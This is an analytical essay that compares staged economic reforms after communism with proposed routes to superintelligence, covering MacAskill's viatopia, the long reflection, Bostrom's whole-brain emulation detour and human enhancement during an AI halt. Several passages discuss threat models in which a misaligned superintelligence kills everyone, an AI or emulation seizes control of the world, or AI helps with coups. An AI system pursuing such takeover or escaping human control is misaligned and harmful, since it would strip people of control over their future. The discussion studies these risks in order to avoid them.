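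When a government freed foreign trade but still controlled energy prices, managers could buy oil and gas at the low domestic price and sell it abroad at the world price. Others borrowed subsidised state credit, which was meant to keep factories running, and lent it at high interest. Local officials kept competitors out of their regions to protect monopolies they profited from. None of these people wanted to bring back central planning, but finishing the reform would have ended their profits. Hellman calls the result a partial reform equilibrium.

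He compares four groups of countries, using World Bank scores of how far each had liberalised. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same income.

| Extent of reform | Output in 1994 (1989 = 100) | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83 | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65 | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57 | 53% |
| Slow | 72 | 30% |

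The countries in the middle did worst on both measures, even worse than those that had hardly reformed. In Russia the Gini coefficient doubled, and the richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points. Hellman says this evidence can't establish causation. Partial reform may have created powerful insiders, or insiders who were already powerful may have kept reform partial. The figures also end in 1994, when most of these countries were only a few years into their transitions.

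Capture of this kind can cancel the advantage of staging in the earlier example. Suppose people who profit from the halfway stage might block the rest of the reform even when the first step shows it would work, leaving the country with only the cost of that step. Each 10 percentage points of that risk lowers the value of staging by 0.5. At 20%, staging is worth +2, the same as leaping, and above 20% staging is worth less.

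Hellman's remedy is to restrain the early winners. He observes that the advanced and high intermediate reformers had changed leaders more than three times on average by the end of 1995, while the slower groups averaged no more than once. Frequent elections may have made it harder for any one group to hold on to its privileges, but again the data can't show that they did.

Rapid reform doesn't remove this problem. Sachs (1992), in *The Economic Transformation of Eastern Europe*, complained that organised interest groups had already slowed Poland's privatisation. Reform can also lose support without any group capturing it. In a model by Mukand and Jain, a reform's early success can weaken support for finishing it, and giving the state more power to compensate the losers sometimes makes this worse.

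### Reform without losers

China's dual-track system protected those who stood to lose from reform by preserving their old entitlements. Lau, Qian and Roland (1997), in *Reform Without Losers*, show how this can make an economy efficient without making anyone worse off. Suppose the plan requires a steelworks to deliver 100 tonnes to a car plant at 50 a tonne, and the market price is 80. If the government freed all steel prices at once, the car plant would pay 3,000 more for the same steel and would have good reason to oppose the reform. Under the dual-track system, the car plant still gets its planned 100 tonnes at 50, and only additional steel sells at 80.

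The steelworks still decides whether to make another tonne by comparing its cost with the market price of 80, as it would in a full market. The car plant keeps a benefit worth 3,000 however much extra steel either firm buys or sells. If the rules allow resale, the car plant can sell its planned steel to a firm with a better use for it and keep the difference. In effect, the plan compensates people without the government having to work out who is losing how much.

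This works only if the state enforces the plan. In the example based on Murphy and colleagues, enforcing deliveries would have stopped the steelworks from abandoning the car plant for a private buyer. Che and Facchini (2007), in *Dual track reforms*, find that when the government's control is incomplete, firms can exploit the gap between the two tracks, and the reform may then waste resources or hurt some people after all. In China, officials and managers with access to goods at plan prices resold them at market prices, which was one of the grievances behind the 1989 protests.

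Ending the plan track creates losers, even if introducing the market track did not. *The Effects of Reforming the Chinese Dual-Track Price System* models a government that raises plan prices and cuts the quantities sold at those prices. In the model, if households differ and can resell goods, state employees lose and others gain. China's growth made these losses easier to manage, because the plan was a small part of a much larger economy by the time the government ended it.

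### Did faster reformers grow faster?

Hellman's table groups countries by how far they had reformed, not by how quickly, so it leaves this question open. Hungary is in the advanced group, although its first elected government explicitly chose a gradual strategy and built on market reforms from the communist period. The figures are therefore evidence that stalling partway through reform is bad, but they provide little evidence about whether reforming slowly is.

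Studies that follow countries over time tend to find that new reforms reduce growth at first, while reforms already in place increase it. This pattern, roughly the J-curve, doesn't settle how fast to reform. The effects of speed are also hard to separate from those of starting conditions. In the spring of 1990, before anyone knew the results, Lipton and Sachs thought that prospects were brightest in East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Yugoslavia, because of their political and economic conditions. Yugoslavia broke up in war, but Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary became advanced reformers, and East Germany became part of a rich market economy. If favourable starting conditions make it easier both to reform and to grow, a simple comparison of countries overstates how much reform contributed to growth.

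War also distorts the averages. Hellman reports that output in the postcommunist countries fell by about 17% on average in 1992, but by about 14% excluding those affected by war. Some countries don't fit the pattern. *Introduction to Transition*, a set of 2007 lecture notes, points out that Belarus and Uzbekistan seemed to be among the best performers in the former Soviet Union despite having reformed the least. The output figures are also questionable, because planned economies counted goods that nobody wanted and much private activity went unrecorded.

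China is the main example for gradual reform, and Qian argues that standard comparisons can't explain its success. Neither China nor Russia had the rule of law, secure private property or a strong financial system in the 1990s. Yet China's economy was less than half the size of Russia's in 1988, and ten years later Russia's was less than half the size of China's. He thinks the difference came from the temporary institutions each country used during its reforms.

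The two countries also began in different positions. In the late 1970s over 70% of Chinese workers were in agriculture, so new industries could hire from the farms before the old state factories had to shrink. In Poland, industry and construction already produced 52% of output in 1987, much of it in heavy industries that a market economy would need less of. Qian replies that most of China's growth came from outside agriculture, which is true, but cheap labour from the farms may have helped make that growth possible. China's government could also enforce a plan, whereas the Soviet state was falling apart by 1991. Even if dual-track reform was the better method, Russia may have been unable to use it in 1992.

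### What carries over to other transitions

Anyone planning a staged transition can ask whether they will learn anything from the first step about the later ones, whether turning back will still be easy when the results come in, and who will profit from the waystation. A company that made its money selling AI at the waystation could, like the managers who sold cheap oil abroad, have a reason to oppose both going back and going further. It would be easier to agree on the conditions for leaving the waystation before anyone had started to profit from it.

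The reformers had a great advantage over anyone planning a route to superintelligence because their destination already existed. Lipton and Sachs advised against choosing between the Western European economic models at first, because all of them shared the institutions that Eastern Europe needed to build, such as commercial law and private ownership. Western countries also supplied Poland with loans, investors and a market for its exports. Even if the reformers were wrong about the path, they could be fairly sure that the destination was worth reaching. They could also recover from serious mistakes. Russia's economy began to grow again in 1999, after losing more than two-fifths of its output over the previous decade.

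## Viatopia and the long reflection: aiming for an intermediate society

Nobody has seen a good society that contains superintelligence, whereas the reformers of 1989 could visit the kind of economy they wanted to build. The philosopher William MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had "no clue what that good society looks like". He suggests aiming for an intermediate society instead.

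In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) calls this waystation viatopia and defines it as an intermediate society "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what such a future would be like. People can often describe a good waystation without knowing the destination. A teenager with no career in mind can still see that an education will be useful, and lost travellers can climb to higher ground to look around.

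A footnote defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An outcome means the whole history of a society, so someone who thinks a dictator's seizure of power would spoil even a pleasant future can count the seizure against that future.

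Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A society with a 55% chance of the best outcome and a 45% chance of extinction is a viatopia, because its expected value is 55, but a society certain to reach a pleasant future worth 30 is not. MacAskill offers another test for people who don't think value can be measured like this. It requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The society with a 45% chance of extinction would fail that test. The expected-value test therefore allows much more danger than the phrase "on track" suggests.

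### Utopians and protopians

MacAskill uses "utopianism" for the view that people should work out the ideal end state and aim for it. He objects that writers from Plato's *Republic* onwards have described ideal societies that look dystopian to later readers, and that each generation has been confident of ideas its descendants found obviously wrong. He expects a utopia designed today to fare no better. This record is stronger evidence against detailed blueprints than against single principles, some of which have lasted well. With AI, a utopian might build a superintelligence that follows one moral theory, such as classical utilitarianism, and hand the future over to it. If the theory was wrong, there might be no later generation able to correct it.

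The opposite approach is protopianism, a name MacAskill takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one by one, much as Popper recommended, without a picture of where society should go. MacAskill sees a lot in favour of this, but he thinks it will fail when many huge problems arrive together. Faster AI development, for example, might cure diseases sooner but would leave less time to improve security and coordination. He worries that protopians would take the benefits they can see and neglect the danger of being locked into a bad future.

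Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours in 2026, pointed out that an AI that might soon kill everyone is also an urgent problem. MacAskill replied that this risk is harder to evaluate than present deaths, and that protopianism has no method for deciding which matters more. A protopian could borrow a method, such as ranking problems by how many deaths to expect from each. That would give extinction its due weight, but it would still miss the loss if a comfortable society permanently closed off something far better, because nobody there would see an urgent problem to solve. How often viatopians and protopians would disagree in practice depends on how likely such losses are.

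### Why the target might be narrow

In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill argues that such losses are likely because a near-best future is a narrow target. He disagrees with a common view he calls "easy eutopia", which holds that once humanity gets rid of poverty, disease and dictatorship, freedom and better technology will be enough to reach a near-best future. MacAskill thinks the best future would also contain a great deal of whatever is most valuable, and that the most valuable things may be far better than things that closely resemble them. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests that our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. It also warns that such a world would not be barren or hollow, although the fraction makes it sound that way.

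Population ethics, which compares futures containing different numbers and kinds of lives, provides an example. MacAskill told Wiblin that, on all the well-specified theories so far, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to find the life that produces the most wellbeing from them and copy it over and over. He finds this hard to believe, and in April 2026 he published an alternative, the "saturation view", on which each extra copy of a life adds less value than the last and the total approaches a limit. A richly varied future might waste much of its potential if the older theories are right, while a future of endless copies would waste most of its potential if the saturation view is right. People who committed to one theory now could therefore lose a large part of the future's value even without a catastrophe.

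The width of the target also depends on how mistakes combine. Suppose a future has five important features, such as who exists and how they use the resources of space, and people get each of them 70% right. That future is worth 70% of the best one if its value is the average of the five, but only about 17% if its value is their product. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive in reasonable comfort will think the target is wide. MacAskill agrees that viatopia is much less interesting if a near-best future is easy to reach, since people would probably get there anyway.

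A narrow target is a reason to delay choosing only if later people will aim better. They might if most people with power converge on the right moral view and act on it. MacAskill sees several ways this could fail. People may not want to reflect, or may reason well from bad starting intuitions. He thinks the most likely failure is that they accept the arguments and do nothing, as many people now do with arguments for vegetarianism.

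He puts more hope in compromise, in which a minority with the right values trades with everyone else. One group might care mostly about Earth, while another wants to create as many happy lives as possible in other star systems. If they divide space accordingly, each could get nearly everything it wants.

Trade is less helpful when two groups want the same resources for different things. Suppose each has half the resources and considers the other's idea of a happy life one-tenth as valuable as its own. Without a deal, each gets 55% of what it wants (half at full value and half at a tenth). A hybrid kind of life would improve on this only if both groups considered it more than 55% as valuable as their own ideal, and MacAskill doubts that such hybrids are common. His biggest worry is extortion. If campaigners paid farmers to close factory farms, somebody could threaten to open the worst one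 imaginable unless the campaigners paid him too.

### What a viatopia would contain

Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill proposes "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for. His provisional list is material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk.

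He adds conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep a wide range of futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values. It should organise public deliberation so that better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that help people achieve what they value as fully as possible. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn.

Some of these goods conflict. Technological capability can raise catastrophic risk, and people who value their faith or ideology above everything may want protection from reflection that could weaken it. Without knowing how much each item matters, we can't use the list to decide whether to speed up AI development or slow it down, and MacAskill says we can't use protopianism to decide this either. His formal definition would settle the question in principle, since the better choice is the one that adds more expected value, but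 nobody has good estimates of the probabilities or the values.

The hardest of these conflicts is over how power should be distributed. Some people who worry about extinction want a very small number of actors, perhaps only one, to guide humanity through the dangerous period, because every additional group able to build a misaligned superintelligence or an engineered pathogen adds risk. MacAskill calls this view "not insane" in substance but rejects it. He thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral view and would keep it even after reflection. People who win total power tend to be unusually ruthless, and once they have it, they no longer have equals whose disagreement might improve their values.

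An example with invented numbers shows how much risk this argument could justify. Suppose that if power is concentrated, humanity has a 95% chance of survival, but the surviving future is worth only 20 out of 100. If power is widely spread, the chance of survival is 80% and the surviving future is worth 50. The expected values are 19 and 40, and spreading power would still be better if its chance of survival fell to 39%. Neither society is a viatopia by MacAskill's definition, which requires an expected value of 50. If both surviving futures were worth the same, concentrating power would be better.

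### The long reflection

MacAskill and Toby Ord had earlier promoted one version of this idea, the long reflection. Humanity would first reach "existential security", a condition in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is very low. It would then spend a long time working out what is valuable before committing to anything as large and hard to reverse as settling space. It would try to fulfil its potential only after that. Ord wrote in 2020 that the middle stage might last for centuries or more, and MacAskill suggested in 2018 that it might take a million years.

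The first stage would have to be very safe to last that long. If the risk from engineered pandemics stayed at Ord's estimate for this century, the chance of a catastrophe from them alone would reach 29% over a thousand years. Even natural risks, which Ord estimates to be much lower, would add up to a 63% chance over a million years. To reflect for that long, a society would have to become much safer than the world was before nuclear weapons.

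MacAskill now thinks it would be unwise to assume that the reflection must be long. Superintelligent systems could do so much thinking that it might take little calendar time. This would nearly eliminate the risk from waiting, but it would also mean relying on AI for moral reasoning before anyone knew whether that reasoning was good.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, attacked the original proposal. To postpone all irreversible change, a society would have to stop people everywhere from making such changes for as long as the reflection lasted. Hanson sees a real possibility that the regime would continue forever. He also argues that allowing only the changes needed for philosophical discussion would itself change society profoundly. People raised under such rules might come to prefer talking about change to making any, much as the managers who profited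 from half-reformed economies came to prefer those economies.

A reply in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* accepts that the long reflection sounds dystopian but argues that it is better than the alternatives, which include AI destroying humanity and economic competition among emulated minds gradually stripping away human values. The reply also suggests that Hanson underestimates how strongly people already prefer the status quo. This is a good defence unless a shorter or narrower restriction would also prevent those outcomes, in which case Hanson's objection to the long reflection stands.

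Hanson also said in a later comment that he had no great confidence that constraints drawn up after a long reflection would improve a society of emulated humans or the ages that followed it. Economic reformers can learn from a first step by seeing whether output rises, but people would have more trouble telling whether a thousand years of moral philosophy had brought them closer to the truth.

### Knowing a good waystation when you see one

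Several readers doubted that people could identify a viatopia without first knowing what the best future is. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. If they aren't, aiming for viatopia instead of utopia gains nothing.

Some of MacAskill's goods, such as a lower risk of nuclear war, would help nearly everyone, whatever they want from the future. As Sen pointed out, people can recognise some improvements without ranking everything. But people can't judge other goods on the list without a standard they don't share. In another comment on the essay, Wei Dai observed that people strongly disagree about which arguments are better, so they would also disagree about whether the better ones were winning. He thinks most people lack both the cognitive capacity and a good enough philosophical tradition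 to reflect well on their values, and he expects AI to make this worse or not help enough. He thinks building a viatopia may require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

The definition doesn't assume any particular view of the best future, but judging whether an actual society meets it requires some views about value. For instance, whether AI systems should have political power depends partly on whether their interests matter morally. MacAskill's approach postpones many moral questions, but that one would need at least a temporary answer at the start.

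Wiblin asked MacAskill whether viatopia was a vacuous idea. MacAskill conceded that it was "not the most substantive thing" and said he meant it as a framework for organising thought. He added that it still rules out some plans, such as handing the world to a utilitarian AI, or rushing to superintelligence for its medical benefits when a slower route would be less likely to lock in a bad future.

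### Stability without lock-in

A viatopia has to be stable enough to survive attempts to seize power, but flexible enough for people to move on from it. MacAskill proposes entrenching a method for making decisions and leaving the results open. He admires the convention that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 because the delegates agreed on procedures that allowed debate, experiment and later change, when they could have given permanent power to one family.

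The convention also shows how a method can entrench a moral error. The delegates protected slavery, barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and made amendments so difficult that the country abolished slavery only after a civil war. Enslaved people had no part in the procedures meant to correct such errors. If AI systems or future generations turned out to have strong moral claims, a viatopia that excluded them could repeat this mistake.

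*How to Make the Future Better*, another essay in the *Better Futures* series, contains more specific suggestions. MacAskill, who works at Forethought, the research nonprofit behind the essay, would delay decisions about who governs space, make new global institutions explicitly temporary, and try to slow the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI. An institution with an end date needs renewed support to continue, although a sufficiently powerful one might ignore the date.

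He also wants to prevent autocracy after AGI arrives. In *How to make the future better*, a summary of that essay, he explains why advanced AI might concentrate power. Human labour would lose its value, the people who could afford the most computing power would have access to the greatest intelligence, and a whole army could in principle obey one person. His remedies include preventing AI systems from helping with coups and having the armed forces buy AI from several suppliers.

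MacAskill doesn't give a condition for leaving viatopia. One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested never leaving, so that society would always treat its best answer as provisional. This protects against mistaking a narrow end state for the best one. But if some of the best futures require commitments that nobody can reverse, a society that reconsidered everything forever could lose a lot by never making them.

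### Who would build it, and who would agree

Tristan Katz objected to the emphasis on a positive vision. Katz thinks that if the transition to superintelligence is as dangerous as MacAskill believes, the priority should be to delay it until people can make it safe, and any attractive picture of life afterwards should come with a clear warning. Jonas Hallgren replied that delay may be impossible, and that people find it easier to work towards something than to be told what to avoid. Seeking delay is compatible with offering a positive vision, since slowing the intelligence explosion is already on MacAskill's list. But describing an appealing future might encourage people to hurry.

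Another commenter, Simon, suggested that existing institutions might be enough. If governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects, markets could produce a good future without anyone planning it. Ord answered that an efficient market is compatible with a wonderful life for one person and misery for eight billion. In economic theory, markets can reach the best distribution, but only after a suitable transfer of wealth, which might have to be enormous. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential. The proposal therefore depends on governments being able to tax the owners of superintelligence, who might by then be more powerful than the governments.

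People have to be persuaded before any of this can happen. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) divides that task in two. People first have to agree to reflect before making large changes that are hard to reverse, and later they have to act on the conclusions. Arel is optimistic about the general public, since most people are content with a good life and don't insist on the best one, and advanced AI could make them very comfortable during the reflection. But contented people may also see little reason to act on a demanding conclusion, and failing to act would leave them in the kind of pleasant, limited future that MacAskill wants to avoid.

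Arel also thinks AI companies could be sympathetic, and notes that many of their leaders signed principles in 2017 calling for safe and widely beneficial AI. This is weak evidence because signing required little of them, and Arel acknowledges that companies may use such statements to improve their image and that competition pushes them away from these principles. Similarly, a country that adopted viatopian restrictions alone might fall behind others, so Arel expects international agreement to be necessary. Charbel Raphael proposes a set of principles for every organisation building superintelligence to sign, including no irreversible lock-in and no dangerous concentration of power. Signatures would help only if someone could check compliance and respond to violations.

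MacAskill promised further essays on what viatopia would look like in practice. The EA Forum's *Forethought* list of posts, which runs to June 2026, includes no second essay with viatopia in its title, but some of his other work fills in parts of the idea. His essays on AI character, for example, are relevant to how people would reflect. He told Wiblin that an AI asked about a moral dilemma should help the person think it through rather than argue for one moral theory. He also noted that a few people at a few companies currently decide how such systems behave.

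The main constitutional questions remain open. In the same interview, MacAskill listed how widely to distribute power, who should have it, when to make the major decisions, and whether to make them by voting or through markets. He has views on all of them, but said they change a lot and that the questions matter more than his current answers.

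## Emulated or enhanced humans before superintelligence

MacAskill leaves open who should make the major decisions in his intermediate society. Nick Bostrom considered first creating more capable minds, either by making working copies of human brains on computers or by increasing human intelligence through biology. These minds would then manage the rest of the route to superintelligent AI.

*Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom's 2014 article for The Conversation, describes how to copy a brain. Technicians would freeze or vitrify the brain, cut it into thin slices and put these under an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, combine that map with models of how each type of neuron works, and run the result on a powerful computer. Bostrom thinks this would take very sophisticated equipment but no deep theoretical breakthrough.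 According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, notes on an early chapter of his book, the connections and some basic neuron models might be enough detail for a simulation, but the physicist Richard Jones argues that it would have to include individual molecules, which he thinks makes the project infeasible.

### Would emulations be safer than AI?

In *The strategic picture*, a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom examines three reasons to think so and has doubts about each.

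People should understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI's, because they have long experience of what human minds can and can't do. But that experience is only of ordinary minds, and nobody knows how an emulation would respond to changes meant to make it smarter. Careful engineers might instead design an AI to remain understandable as it improved. Today's leading AI systems are far from that ideal, because developers train them on data and then have to investigate what they have produced. There is therefore less reason now than in 2014 to doubt that people would understand emulations better than AI.

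Emulations might also inherit human values. Bostrom warns that this could require a very accurate copy, and that a cruder one might do useful work without sharing the original person's motives. Even a perfect copy might be dangerous, since people can be selfish and cruel. It's hard to predict how even an exceptionally virtuous person would behave after becoming superhumanly intelligent, in a completely alien environment, with a chance to take over the world. Still, an emulation is more likely than an arbitrary AI to want things that humans recognise as worth wanting.

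The remaining claim is that emulations would lead to a slower takeoff. They would use computing power less efficiently than AI can, so there might be less spare hardware for them to expand into. They might also gain only in speed and numbers, while an AI could combine all the available computers into one giant mind. Bostrom isn't convinced that the takeoff would be slower. A slower takeoff would give people more time to respond, but it would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge, and he doubts that this is desirable.

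A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives a reason to expect emulation to arrive suddenly instead. Most technologies improve gradually because engineers have to invent each improvement, but an emulation would copy something that evolution has already produced. The commenter compares this to having an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology locked up nearby. Better lock-picking tools would provide no nanotechnology until somebody opened the lock, when a great deal would become available at once.

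Emulations would also create their own dangers. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that an employer could save an emulation at its most alert, make a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Emulations willing to accept deletion for the good of their group would be far more productive than unwilling ones, so competition would favour them. Shulman calls such groups superorganisms. He cites economic models in which the economy doubles every few weeks and most wages fall below what a human needs to live. A country that banned these practices might soon be at the mercy of one that allowed them.

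Superorganisms might be more willing to start wars too. In Shulman's example, either of two powers can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That is a terrible prospect for people who care about their own survival. A superorganism could replace its dead members from saved copies once it had new hardware, so it would lose much less.

The same ability could help rivals keep a treaty. Each side could contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and regularly restoring the inspectors to an earlier saved state would stop them from taking military secrets home. Shulman concludes that emulations would make it easier to form a single world power, which could prevent ruinous competition or become a permanent tyranny. He thinks the best protection may be to select, test and educate the first emulations very carefully.

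### The second transition

Even if all this went well, the world would still have to get through the transition to AI. Bostrom expects mature AI to be more powerful than emulations, so somebody would eventually have a reason to build it. A world that already had mature AI, however, would need emulations only to preserve particular human minds. Starting with emulations therefore adds a second dangerous transition that going straight to AI would avoid.

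The AI transition might be safer in a world already full of fast-thinking emulations, because the gap between the new AI and the minds trying to control it would be smaller. Bostrom gives this argument little weight, because the AI might still be far ahead of the emulations. The argument would be stronger if the emulations were also wiser or more intelligent than most people, perhaps because their makers had copied exceptional individuals.

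Bostrom also thinks emulation could give the leading project more time. If the project were six months ahead of its closest rival and its emulations ran 100,000 times faster than a human brain, they could work on controlling AI for 50,000 years of their own time before facing competition from other emulations. He assumes that they are cooperative, patient and concerned with safety, and that nobody disturbs them.

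But fast thinking wouldn't speed up experiments in the physical world, and nobody knows whether a human mind would stay sane or keep its values over thousands of years. To counter changes in values, Shulman suggests repeatedly replacing each copy with the saved original. The replacement would know nothing its predecessor had learned, unless it could study the predecessor's notes. Bostrom mentions that the leading project could also gain time by using its head start to take control of the world, but this would bring the concentration of power that MacAskill fears.

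An example with invented numbers shows how much safer the later transition has to be. If going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, the chance of survival is 70%. If creating emulations carries a 10% risk and the later AI transition carries a risk of q, the detour is better when

0.9 × (1 − q) > 0.7

which means that q must be less than about 22%. The emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI by roughly a quarter. If creating them carried a 20% risk, q would have to be below 12.5%, and at 30% the detour could never be better. Waiting for emulations would add further risk, as in the survival formula at the start.

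Bostrom finds the total effect unclear. He therefore thinks the detour is attractive only to someone who is quite pessimistic about biological humans' ability to manage AI, even after allowing for how much people and institutions might improve before they have to manage it.

### When brain research produces AI

Even if it would be better for emulations to come first, trying to create them could lead to a different technology. Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases in which developing one technology strongly tends to lead to another, which may be a necessary step on the way or an obvious next step that people would find hard to resist. Emulation research would provide detailed maps of brains and better models of their circuits, which engineers could use to build neuromorphic AI, a kind of AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person.

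Bostrom expects research on brain emulation to lead to neuromorphic AI before anyone manages even a crude emulation. AI researchers have often borrowed from the study of brains and behaviour, as they did with artificial neural networks and reinforcement learning. He thinks neuromorphic AI would probably be more dangerous than AI designed from first principles, because its makers could copy parts of the brain without understanding why they work. Unlike an emulation, it wouldn't have human motives by default. Pursuing emulation as the safest option could therefore lead to neuromorphic AI, the most dangerous of the three.

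To add this to the example, let the later AI transition carry a 10% risk, so that successful emulation followed by AI gives an 81% chance of survival (0.9 × 0.9). Let c be the chance that the push produces neuromorphic AI instead, with a 40% risk. The detour is still better than going straight to AI when

0.81 × (1 − c) + 0.6 × c > 0.7

so c must be below about 52%. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of this by-product under other assumptions.

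| Risk of the later AI transition | Neuromorphic AI carries a 40% risk | Neuromorphic AI carries a 60% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 34% |
| 10% | 52% | 27% |
| 15% | 39% | 18% |
| 20% | 17% | 6% |

If Bostrom is right that neuromorphic AI would probably come before emulation, c is more than half. The detour would then fail in every case in the table except perhaps the two where neuromorphic AI carries a 40% risk and the later AI transition carries 5% or 10%.

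The result depends on neuromorphic AI being more dangerous than the AI people would otherwise build. Bostrom was comparing it with systems whose designers understood them deeply, but today's developers already use large neural networks they only partly understand. If neuromorphic AI carried the same 30% risk as going straight to AI, the chance of survival would be 70% even if a push for emulation failed completely. The push would still do harm if it brought dangerous AI sooner, when people had made less progress on controlling it.

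Bostrom recommends promoting emulation only if it is likely to arrive at about the same time as AI. If emulations would arrive first anyway, hurrying them would only reduce the time for preparation. If AI would arrive much earlier, promoting emulation would not change the order.

### Halting AI to enhance people

Bostrom's 2014 article calls enhancing human biology first "perhaps the most attractive path" to superintelligence, even though he expects smarter people to build AI sooner. Whether the added intelligence is worth the lost time depends on the kind of problem people face. For example, if a future weapon would give every war a one-in-ten chance of ending in existential catastrophe, people would need time to learn to live in peace. Greater intelligence might do little to speed that learning, and it would bring the weapon sooner.

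He thinks controlling AI requires foresight and theoretical insight more than experience. If smarter researchers do the same work in less time, a shorter wait for superintelligence does no harm. He expects enhancement to help with controlling AI more than with building it, because building it can rely more on trial and error. Smarter people are also more likely to recognise that control is important. But much alignment research now consists of experiments on trained models, so trial and error matters more in alignment than he expected.

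In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international ban on AI development, because they expect a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. They suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence, so that more capable people can return to the problem later. The ban would also keep smarter computer scientists from bringing superintelligence closer while it held.

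Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is less enthusiastic about enhancement. In July 2026 the group published a scenario in which the United States and China negotiate a slowdown, and sketched a longer shutdown as an alternative. When a reader asked online why the shutdown plan didn't include enhancing human intelligence, Kokotajlo replied that it was only one of several ways the world could become better prepared. He listed others, such as better public understanding, reliable lie detectors and making developers prove that their systems are safe.

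He also thought enhancement could backfire. A generation of genetically enhanced children might race to build superintelligence and get there faster because they were smarter. Brain implants might make people slightly insane, and a million users might adopt the unsafe versions while scientists were still working on safer ones.

The reader thought Kokotajlo's alternatives were much weaker than enhancement, except possibly better public understanding, which might itself depend on enhancement. If everyone's IQ were three standard deviations (about 45 points) lower, people would probably never notice the dangers of superintelligence, even if they managed to build it. A population with IQs three standard deviations higher might see options nobody today has thought of. The reader appealed to the reversal test, which asks people who oppose raising some quantity whether they would like to lower it.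 Anyone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present level is best.

The reader expected most enhanced people to oppose racing and to try to stop the few who wanted to race. Society might also find ways to enhance wisdom. The reader suspected that the disagreement was really about how hard alignment is, and suggested that people today might be further from understanding it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. If so, aiming to build superintelligence within a few decades could be a mistake, and wiser successors should decide when to try.

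Kokotajlo answered that many of the people racing towards superintelligence, including staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, already have very high IQs. This shows that high intelligence doesn't reliably prevent racing, though not that it causes racing, since anyone able to build advanced AI is likely to be unusually bright. Enhancement might produce more people like Yudkowsky but also more people like those he wants to stop, and the balance could depend on who had access to it and what their employers rewarded.

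He had also assumed at first that the reader meant a small group of geniuses. Raising the whole world's IQ by three standard deviations would be a much bigger change, and he thought it almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely even within 60. Most people would have to stop finding the technology abhorrent and start using it, which probably wouldn't happen until the first enhanced children had grown up. He put the minimum at about 40 years, even if everything moved extremely quickly. A small group could exist much sooner, but the reader's hopes for a wiser society would then depend on a few people persuading everyone else.

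### How long a halt would have to last

Emulation is still far off. *The strategic picture* put it at least 15 or 20 years away in 2014, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* estimates that the necessary technologies might be available very roughly mid-century. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and recordings of activity in many of its neurons.

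One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion argued that reproducing how neurons behave is a bigger obstacle to emulation than mapping their connections, because the map doesn't reveal that behavior. The roundworm *C. elegans* supports this view. It has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since the 1980s, but they still can't use it to predict everything the worm does. The same participant considered emulation much riskier than most other ways of enhancing human intelligence.

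By contrast, in the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments don't intervene. On that forecast, Bostrom's condition that emulation and AI arrive at about the same time doesn't hold, and developing emulations first would require a long halt to AI development, as the Yudkowsky and Soares plan does.

Enhancing adults would allow the shortest halt, and a participant said Yudkowsky considers it the most important priority after a pause. But nobody has a method that works. A contributor called kman, who co-wrote a widely read proposal for raising adult intelligence by editing genes in the brain, said the proposal had been "very overly optimistic". It would need big breakthroughs both in editing genes and in delivering the edits to brain cells. Kman still wanted a huge project to attempt this, and was starting an organisation to study possible methods.

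Even accurate gene editing might come too late for an adult. The brain prunes its long-range connections and fixes many others in place as it matures, so genes that affect intelligence may have most of their effect in childhood. Brain-computer interfaces avoid this problem, but the proposed ways of using them to increase intelligence, such as linking several brains together or connecting a brain to extra lab-grown neural tissue, are all speculative.

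Changing genes before birth looks more promising. Kman thought it quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. Another participant expected it to be able to raise intelligence by at least two standard deviations, and quite possibly three to six, in a single generation. The main uncertainty was whether the benefits of many favourable genes would keep adding up at levels of intelligence far above any seen today. These are enthusiasts' opinions, and testing them would mean waiting for children to grow up.

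If clinics could start in 10 to 20 years and the children needed another 25 to become researchers, the first of them would begin work 35 to 45 years from now. Scientists might use existing AI to speed up the laboratory research, but the children would still take just as long to grow up.

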